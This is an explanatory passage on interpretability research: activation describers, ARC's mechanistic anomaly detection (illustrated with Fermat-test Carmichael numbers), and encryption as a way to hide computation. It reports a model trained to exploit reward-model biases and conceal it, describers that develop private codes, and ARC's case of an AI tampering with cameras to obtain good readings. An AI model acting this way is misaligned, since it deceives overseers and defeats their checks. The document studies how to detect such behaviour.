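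In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with six kinds of fact, including currencies and the sports that athletes play. They compared describers with an ordinary copy of the same model that read the text but received no activations.

| Average accuracy | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Describer trained with Pan's method | 64% | 61% |
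| Untrained model given an activation | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model that reads the text | 64% | 68% |

Next, they trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions from the recovered text. It answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for the describer, and 76% of the questions about athletes' sports, compared with 84% for the describer. The activations therefore preserve enough of the text that a describer could succeed on most of these tasks by reconstructing what the target read. In a third experiment, the target and the describer had learned different facts, and the descriptions often reflected the describer's knowledge.

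Li and colleagues' results show that these benchmarks can't rule out the possibility that describers only recover text, though the results don't prove it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own benchmarks, which a model that read the full input would probably pass.

### The same text with different secrets

One way to separate the possible sources of a description is to give the target model a secret that is in neither the text nor the describer. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of a Gemma model, each fine-tuned (trained further) to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Their describer, trained only on the original model, named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

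They also fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, and gave the describer activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The describer's accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained describer. It was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These figures are low, but it is unclear how much of this knowledge the activations for a name contain.

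Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a stricter control. They applied the published verbalizers for four open models, without further training, to copies of those models that each hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The three copies of each model received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. At the positions where the text was identical, the verbalizer named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text and the verbalizer were the same in each comparison, so only the activations could explain the difference.

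The comparison with other copies matters because some words appear often in the descriptions whatever the copy's secret is. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that "book" appeared in 40% of one model's descriptions for copies whose secret was a different word. A high success rate for the copy whose secret was "book" would therefore be weak evidence that the descriptions had revealed it.

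A more elaborate test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is weaker evidence on this point. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents that could read descriptions of its activations identified the cause of this behavior without searching the training data, but agents with sparse autoencoders did not do so reliably. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so its weights already held information about the study. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the hidden behavior and its cause, but finding out what the activations contain requires a verbalizer without that information, as in Torrielli's experiment.

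Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found cases where a text-only baseline does worse than activation descriptions. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when it read a few descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions seem to bring out information that the model holds but can't easily report. That information was still available in the text, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

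Training data can also discourage text recovery. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) split a model's written reasoning in two and trained a describer to answer questions about the second part using activations from the first. Another model chose questions that would be hard to answer from the first part's text. With this and three other changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. In a separate test, they asked the original describer why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when based on the last activation alone and 2.10 when based on the last 50, which was better than an ordinary model that read the full text.

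### Using a describer on another model

The secret-word experiments show that a describer trained on one model can also work on a fine-tuned copy of it. This kind of fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so most of the model's internal form probably stays the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report good transfer between fine-tuned versions, although they did not study it carefully.

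Longer training can change the internal form more. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to a model and then trained it further. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' performance had fallen nearly to chance. A linear map with a constant shift, fitted to activations from before and after the further training, restored the probes in all nine cases, while a rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. The information was therefore still there, and a fairly simple state map could undo the change in form. A describer may need a similar correction when the model it describes is trained further.

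Transfer between different models is harder. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral describer on Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was 0%, compared with 79% for a Llama describer. The Ministral describer's best result on any of the six tasks was 20%.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) did better by training a separate adapter for each target and layer. The adapter turns an activation into artificial tokens that the describer can process. The adapter first learns to make the describer reproduce the target's input text, and then the adapter and describer learn to answer questions. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen describer worked with Llama, Gemma and Yi models of up to 34 billion parameters.

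| Describer for Llama's activations | Overlap with the correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama itself | 0.286 |
| Qwen, fully trained on Llama's activations | 0.274 |
| Qwen, trained on its own activations, with a new adapter for Llama | 0.257 |

An exact match would score 1, so all three were often wrong or worded their answers differently. When the researchers removed the adapter's output but kept the trained describer, it could still classify texts fairly well but became much worse at recalling facts and summarising. The activations therefore supplied most of the information for those two tasks.

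These results are weaker evidence of a shared internal form than the scores suggest. The first stage teaches the adapter to recover the input, and the questions are about that input, which any model that read the same text could have recorded. The standard adapter also has about 241 million trainable parameters. A single rotation that translates between two models' embeddings is much stronger evidence of a common structure, because a rotation is far less flexible.

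*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports that a describer for a 27-billion-parameter model can also explain features from smaller models through light adapters. It beat a 1-billion-parameter model's own describer on all three test sets, but brought no gain for a 4-billion-parameter model.

Models often describe their own activations better than other models do, and some researchers have treated this as a sign of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the design, since a model already works in its own representational space and any other model would first need the activations translated.

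As with translated embeddings, even a describer that worked on every model wouldn't show whether the models use the same algorithm. For example, the description "the number of ones so far is odd" would be correct for both Program A and Program B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their descriptions cover what an activation encodes at one point and currently can't show which algorithm a model implements.

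### Checking what a description claims

A good reconstruction score does not show that a description is true. Suppose a verbalizer writes "even" when the stored parity is odd and "odd" when it is even, and its reconstructor learns to reverse the swap. The reconstruction is perfect, but every description is false. This is the same swap as in Program C, except that the labels are English words.

Dingeto found private codes of this kind in all five standard training runs on a small artificial task where the truth of every statement was known. To detect them, he replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on that verbalizer's descriptions. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction then fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to matter.

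Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in Claude by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstruction score dropped only slightly, which suggests the information isn't hidden in unusual wording. But "even" keeps its meaning when translated into French, so this test alone would not catch a code that swaps the meanings of words.

Dingeto also tested descriptions from a published verbalizer for a Qwen model by replacing one claim at a time with a false one and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84, but changing a specific claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 tested. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction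 seems to depend mainly on the gist of the description.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. The paper argues that the true description might still lose to a fluent one with a single false claim, because training rewards descriptions for distinguishing one activation from another, which may have little to do with whether each claim is true.

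Longer training doesn't necessarily improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that results on every test improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer. Rewarding true claims from the start made the descriptions vague, so the researchers rewarded them only in a short final phase, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate.

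*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) traces part of the problem to the reward. For example, one description might fit activations that are −1 or 1 with equal probability, while another fits activations that are 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2 with equal probability. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so both descriptions get the same reward. The paper's alternative scores a description by the whole range of activations it allows. This kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported details.

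Asking a describer the same question repeatedly can filter out guesses. Bauer and colleagues asked for a secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. This filter can't detect a constant bias, such as a describer that outputs "book" for every model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also points out that a concept can be present in an activation even if the describer doesn't mention it.

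A stronger check is to change a claim in the description and see whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, edited related words, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

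Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might just have made that word more likely. In another test, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, but it is not conclusive, because an added vector, like a swapped activation, can trigger pathways that normal runs never use.

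A description can also be tested by whether it helps predict what the model would do on a different input. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions and marked the correct option in the first 30, but a wrong one in the last. When the model answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the misleading mark and ran it again to see whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to work this out from the description alone. The results improved early in training and then stayed flat, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done on a different input. They point to an earlier study in which several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the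 prompt would change a model's behaviour.

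## Prime tests and encrypted programs, where sameness is hard to detect

A fact about a program can be true and still take too long to discover, so researchers who swap activations or train describers may not find the state map, or the difference between two mechanisms, that they are looking for, even if it exists. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows moderately with the size of the problem, for example with its square. Trying every key to an encrypted message isn't efficient, because each extra digit in the key multiplies the work by ten. An observer with limited time may therefore fail to notice that two systems do the same computation, or that one output came about in two different ways.

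### Good readings for bad reasons

In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical AI safety research, asks about such outputs. Suppose an AI system predicts what its sensors would show after each possible action and chooses the action with the best predicted readings. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the sensors are cameras that watch a diamond in a vault. The system may predict pictures of a diamond because the diamond will stay there or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. If tampering is easier than guarding the diamond, a search for good readings will tend to find ways of tampering.

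ARC hoped to solve this using only the fact that the two cases work differently inside the predictor. Normally the cameras agree because they all show the same real diamond, but after tampering they agree because somebody designed the false pictures to match. In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers explain why good readings usually occur and then flag any case that the explanation doesn't cover.

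ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers a simple case. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that change by fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Scientists who don't know the rules have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so by chance B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this happen a hundred times as often. They train a model that reproduces the readings, and it happens to work by filling a grid at random and simulating the rules. The extra cases occur because the five cells of a glider appear in the right place and nothing gets in their way. To tell whether a new case has this cause, a program checks whether both things happened in the simulation. If they didn't, the case was a coincidence or had some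 other cause.

This check is quick because the explanation refers to particular cells at particular times, but it can be too strict. A glider gun is a pattern that sends out a stream of gliders, and ARC expects the simple method to flag these gliders as anomalies because they formed in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher raises the same worry about the vault. If a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI system defeats them with its own swarm, the diamond is safe for a reason that never came up in training. The researcher suspects that the method would flag even an unfamiliar drill.

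Existing detectors are also unreliable. Johnston et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many kinds of detector on language models with deliberate quirks. Some worked well on certain tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

### A test that 561 passes

The glider was easy to find because the model simulated every cell. ARC's hardest example is a test for prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. The Fermat test checks a number *n* without looking for divisors:

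1. Pick a random whole number *a* smaller than *n*.
2. Find the remainder of aⁿ after division by *n*. Repeated squaring makes this fast even for enormous numbers.
3. If the remainder is *a*, the number passes.

Every prime passes, whatever *a* is. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁷ is 128, or 18 × 7 + 2, so the remainder is 2, which equals *a*. Most other numbers fail. For n = 9 and a = 2, 2⁹ is 512, or 56 × 9 + 8, so the remainder is 8, not 2. A few pass for some values of *a*. For example, 341, which is 11 × 31, passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3, where the remainder is 168.

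The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, yet it passes the test with every *a*. This follows from a theorem by the mathematician Pierre de Fermat. If a prime *p* doesn't divide *a*, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 after division by *p*. So if *a* shares no factor with 561, a² leaves 1 after division by 3, a¹⁰ leaves 1 after division by 11, and a¹⁶ leaves 1 after division by 17. The exponents 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, so a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 after division by each of the three primes, and therefore also after division by 561. Multiplying by *a* shows that a⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave the same remainder after division by 561. If *a* is a multiple of one of the three primes, then *a* and a⁵⁶¹ both leave 0 after division by that prime, so they still agree.

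A composite number that passes the Fermat test for every *a* is called a Carmichael number. Between 2 and 1,000, all 168 primes pass for every *a*, and 561 is the only composite that does.

A number *n* with no repeated prime factor passes for every *a* exactly when *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. (ARC's post leaves out the condition about repeated factors, but it is necessary, since 9 fails even though 2 divides 8.) A prime meets this requirement trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The composite number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. Primes and numbers like 561 therefore pass the test for different reasons.

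ARC compares primes to a diamond that is really in the vault, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. A random number that passes the Fermat test is almost certainly prime, and a training scene that shows a diamond almost certainly contains one. Searching for special cases is riskier. If someone defines "prime" as passing the Fermat test and looks for a prime multiple of 11 greater than 11, the search rejects 22, 33, 44 and every later multiple until it reaches 561, a Carmichael number, because no such prime exists. If protecting the diamond is hard enough, an AI system that searches for good camera pictures could arrive at tampering in the same way.

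A predictor of this kind might contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases. In that case, it couldn't report the tampering even if trained to answer truthfully, just as the Fermat test alone can't show whether 561 is prime.

### What better prime tests show

Mathematicians can efficiently distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that, if n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. It takes the power aⁿ⁻¹ and repeatedly halves the exponent. With n = 561 and a = 2, the remainders are 1 for the exponent 560, 1 for 280, and 67 for 140. Since 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, its remainder is also 1, so 561 is not prime. The calculation also gives factors of 561, because 67 − 1 = 66 shares the factor 33 with it and 67 + 1 = 68 shares the factor 17.

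Another test uses an unknown, X. If *n* is prime, (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ once you replace each coefficient with its remainder after division by *n*. For n = 3, (1 + X)³ is 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, and the two middle terms drop out. For n = 4, (1 + X)⁴ is 1 + 4X + 6X² + 4X³ + X⁴, and 2X² remains, so 4 isn't prime. For large numbers, the test keeps the expression short by treating some small power of X as 1.

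The prime test is therefore not a counterexample to ARC's hope that any two sufficiently different mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. ARC knew of no counterexample when it published the post. Still, the author gave only about a 20% chance that a precise version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

One reason to doubt the claim is that it covers every possible computation, so it would have consequences throughout mathematics, and nobody has yet defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search properly for counterexamples. Another is that people knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they first had a fast test that caught Carmichael numbers. A training procedure might likewise find a predictor without finding anything that separates its two mechanisms. ARC sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a better one automatically.

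The result of a calculation can also depend on a structure that the calculation never produces. Suppose a manager wants to give each worker a different job. The manager makes a table with a row per worker and a column per job, entering a random number where the worker can do the job and 0 elsewhere. The determinant, a single number calculated from the table, is almost certainly non-zero if a full assignment exists, and is 0 if none does. If Ann can do both jobs and Bob only the first, the rows might be (3, 5) and (2, 0), and the determinant is 3 × 0 − 5 × 2 = −10. A computer can quickly find the determinant of a large table without producing an assignment.

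If some mechanisms can't be told apart efficiently, ARC thinks the problem would affect much more than its own method. Rewarding honest answers wouldn't help, since training can't produce a detector that doesn't exist, and interpretability would fail for the same reason. Researchers would need some further fact about tampering. For example, they might make the sensors so robust that nobody could tamper with them by accident, and then look for signs of a deliberate attempt.

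### Explanations that exist but may be hard to find

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* asks whether surprising behaviour in a circuit always has a checkable explanation. A reversible circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about a thousand of them would also end in ten zeros, so it would be astonishing if none did. ARC conjectures that every circuit with this property, at any size, has a short explanation that a fast program can verify, and that 99% of random circuits have no explanation the program would accept. The conjecture doesn't imply that anyone can find the explanation quickly.

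In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who became ARC's executive director again in 2026, writes that every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation. ARC also needs the explanation to be not much harder to find than the phenomenon itself, which might be found by training a network, for example. Christiano puts the chance of that at less than 50–50.

The former ARC researcher is more pessimistic, even where it is clear what counts as an anomaly. Suppose a fast, untrusted model usually gives the same answers as a slow, trusted one, and the aim is to detect when their answers differ without running the slow one. In chess, the slow model could follow every possible continuation to the end of the game, while the fast one is a neural network that often picks the same moves. The researcher can't imagine how to match the network's activations to parts of that search. The two models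 differ in the way Programs A and D do, but on an enormous scale, and there may be no state map between them.

### Adding numbers without seeing them

With encryption, a state map certainly exists, because somebody builds the system around it. Take a code that works modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. The owner hides the number 12 by adding a secret key, 37, to get 49, and hides 30 by adding another key, 58, to get 88. A stranger who receives 49 and 88 adds them to get 137 and keeps 37, which equals the first key only by coincidence. The owner subtracts the sum of the keys, 95, and gets −58. This is 42 modulo 100, the sum of 12 and 30.

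```
(49, 88)  ---- add ---->  37
    |                      |
 decrypt                decrypt
    |                      |
    v                      v
(12, 30)  ---- add ---->  42
```

This is the commuting square from the parity programs, with decryption as the state map. The stranger does the owner's addition but learns nothing about the numbers, because for each number from 0 to 99, exactly one key would turn it into 49.

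Program A can run on encrypted bits in the same way. Suppose the input is 1, 1, 0 and the key is 1, 0, 1, where a key bit of 1 flips the input bit.

| | After one bit | After two bits | After three bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted bit received | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity stored | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity of the key so far | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True parity of the input | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Where the key's parity is 1, the stored value is the opposite of the true one. Program C swaps the labels 0 and 1 at every step, but here the key determines which steps swap them. Without the key, the stored values 0, 1, 0 fit all eight possible inputs equally well.

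This code doesn't work for multiplication. The product of 49 and 88 is 4,312, which includes 12 × 30 but also 12 × 58 and 37 × 30. The owner can't remove those extra terms with the keys alone, because that would require already knowing the hidden numbers.

### What fully homomorphic encryption adds

Fully homomorphic encryption allows any computation on encrypted data. Cryptographers had wanted a way to do this since 1978, and Craig Gentry found the first in 2009. A simplified scheme based on a similar idea encrypts a single bit. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, the owner adds a small even number and a multiple of 101. The bit 1 might become 1 + 4 + 707 = 712, or 1 + 2 + 404 = 407. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

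The sum of 712 and 407 is 1,119, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 101. Since 8 is even, the hidden sum is 0, which is correct because 1 plus 1 is 0 modulo 2. The product is 289,784, which leaves a remainder of 15. Since 15 is odd, the hidden product is 1. Adding and multiplying bits this way is enough to build any logic circuit.

But the remainders grow with each multiplication. The two original remainders were 5 and 3, and their product's was 15. If we multiply by another hidden 1 whose remainder is 7, the new remainder should be 105. Dividing by 101 leaves 4, which is even, so decryption gives 0 instead of 1. Gentry's solution was to refresh a number before its remainder gets too large, by carrying out the decryption itself under encryption.

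The stranger still knows which operations the computer performs. To hide the program as well, the owner can encrypt its code and have the stranger run a general-purpose interpreter on it. The stranger then learns little more than the program's maximum length and the number of steps it took.

The state map is short. In the simplified scheme, it consists of dividing the encrypted number by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd. A rule that allows only simple maps would therefore allow this one, unlike the giant look-up tables that match a rock or an untrained network to any algorithm. Every hidden bit also has its own encrypted number, and the results are right for every combination of bits, so the encrypted program seems to meet Chalmers's conditions for carrying out the original one. But the map is hard to find without the key. A search would find 101 almost instantly, but real keys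 are so large that no known method finds them efficiently.

### How safe the hiding place is

Nobody has proved that breaking these schemes is hard. Most modern ones depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In one common version, called learning with errors, an attacker has to recover secret numbers from many equations that all involve the same secrets and are all slightly wrong.

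Attacks on these problems have become a test of AI systems. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for some problems about lattices with extra structure. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than any in use. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), researchers who reviewed the work say the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that a group of outside cryptographers nevertheless expects improvements soon.

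The result matters for homomorphic encryption because its most efficient schemes use structured lattices. In CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says the attack affects these schemes but not a much slower one based on plain learning with errors. Anthropic's other three papers raised the company's confidence in lattices without the extra structure. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Simon had announced an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three other researchers proved in August that it could not work. The claim that nobody can find the map without the key still holds in practice, but the evidence for it is a long record of failed attacks.

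### Encrypted minds

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson retells a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. Somebody runs an encrypted simulation of your brain and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems only to turn random strings into other random strings. The question is whether it produces your consciousness.

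In October 2025, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that it probably would. Taylor assumes that an ordinary computer simulation of a brain can be conscious and that some encryption scheme can resist any computer that physics allows. The argument then removes the key in stages:

1. **The key is beside the computer.** Encryption is then only an extra layer of software. If a company used simulated people as workers, it could hardly spare them the experience of work by encrypting them and decrypting the results.
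2. **Somebody moves the key away, one centimetre at a time, up to a light-year.** If consciousness disappeared on the way, either a single centimetre would make the difference or it would fade without any effect on the results.
3. **Somebody destroys the distant key.** Nothing near the computer changes, and it would be strange if a mind depended on an event a light-year away that can't yet have affected it.

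The same reasoning applies to a simulated robot that senses its surroundings and draws conclusions, whether or not it is conscious. It suggests that the encrypted program keeps doing the robot's computation after the last key is destroyed. This is easier to accept than the conclusion about consciousness, because destroying a key removes someone's means of translating the encrypted states but doesn't change how those states relate to the original program's.

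Taylor concludes that somebody who knew the complete physical state of the universe still couldn't efficiently work out what the encrypted mind believes, although the mind itself has those beliefs. Taylor sees three possibilities. The facts about the mind may be hard to compute even from everything that is real, reality may have more computing power than physics, or reality may contain more information than physics describes. Taylor finds the first the least intuitive, and the other two would mean that physics isn't the whole of reality.

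Critics compare the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The atmosphere and the light determine how a rainbow looks to an observer, but calculating its exact appearance from the position of every particle may be hopelessly difficult. Nobody concludes from this that rainbows go beyond physics. The critics argue that Taylor has confused what physics determines with what an observer can calculate. Taylor replies that it isn't clear the rainbow calculation is hard in the same sense, and that if it is, rainbows raise the same puzzle. The critics have the stronger argument about computation, because a state map can exist whether or not anyone has time to find it.

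Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, argue against the assumption that simulations can have the experiences of the people they imitate. They use the fact that one encrypted text can have two meanings under two keys. In a simplified scheme, the key is a number, and dividing the encrypted number by it leaves an odd remainder for the bit 1 and an even remainder for 0. The number 16 leaves 1 after division by 5 and 2 after division by 7, so it stands for 1 if the key is 5 and 0 if the key is 7. Squaring 16 gives 256, which leaves 1 after division by 5 and 4 after division by 7. The same multiplication has therefore calculated 1 × 1 = 1 under one key and 0 × 0 = 0 under the other.

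Wegloop and Vach similarly argue that one encrypted run could simulate both a person hearing a question and a person watching a cat play with yarn. If the experience depends only on what the computer does, it would have to be two different experiences at once. If it also depends on how somebody produced the encrypted input, nobody could say which experience results, because a random number generator might have produced the same input. They conclude that nobody can simulate a particular conscious experience.

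One reply is that the run produces both experiences, much as a single device can be both an AND gate and an OR gate. Wegloop and Vach object that almost any physical process would then produce a vast number of experiences. Their objection is weaker if only simple state maps count. Messages with two meaningful decryptions are also rare unless somebody designs them. A 128-bit key allows 2¹²⁸ decryptions, while a million-bit message could be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts, so almost every wrong key gives nonsense. But somebody could construct such a message, so anyone who thinks that a simulation has exactly one experience needs another answer.

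Aaronson explores another possible answer without claiming that it is correct. Perhaps a conscious system must constantly and irreversibly turn microscopic events into lasting records, as a brain may do in ways that nobody can copy exactly. A simulation on an ordinary digital computer would not meet this requirement, encrypted or not, because the computer has a clean layer of bits that anyone can copy.

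Aaronson's later post *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes a scenario from the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Many encryption schemes have a public key that anyone can use to encrypt and a private key for decrypting. Alice has some encrypted emails but only the public key. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the simulation with the public key and has it read the emails. Inside the encryption, the simulated Alice would seem to read them in plain text. But she can't bring the contents out, because that would amount to breaking the encryption. If the computer ran everything backwards to restore her original state, she would forget what she had read. Aaronson thinks most people would see this as a puzzle about which systems count as Alice, not as a way of solving a hard problem.

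### Do trained networks hide their computations?

Obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it and read its answers but can't see how it works, is a closer match for a network that answers in plain English than homomorphic encryption is. Homomorphic encryption fits poorly because its results come out encrypted. The network would have to decrypt them, so anyone who had all of its weights would also have the key.

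Obfuscation is easy for three-bit parity. Writing out all the answers of either Program A or Program B produces Program D's table, so nobody can tell from the table which program it came from. For long inputs, the table would be too large. Indistinguishability obfuscation is meant to achieve the same effect with a program of manageable size. If two programs are equally long and compute the same function, no efficient method should be able to tell their scrambled versions apart.

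According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that such obfuscation is possible for any program, including a neural network. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no efficient analysis of the finished network could recover the original algorithm. This theoretical possibility doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks. ARC presents it as a worst case and reports no trained network that hides its computation this way.

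Some networks are readable. Those that learned modular addition, for example, kept their variables in simple waves. But this is only weak reassurance about larger models, because the known examples include only computations that researchers managed to decode. Some describers learned to write false descriptions, which shows that training can produce a private code, though replacing the reconstructor was enough to expose it.

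ARC's approach to the worst case is to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights, much like watching the owner choose the key instead of trying to guess it afterwards. This work is at an early stage, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example. ARC has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection for now, and nobody there has yet managed to state it as a precise conjecture.
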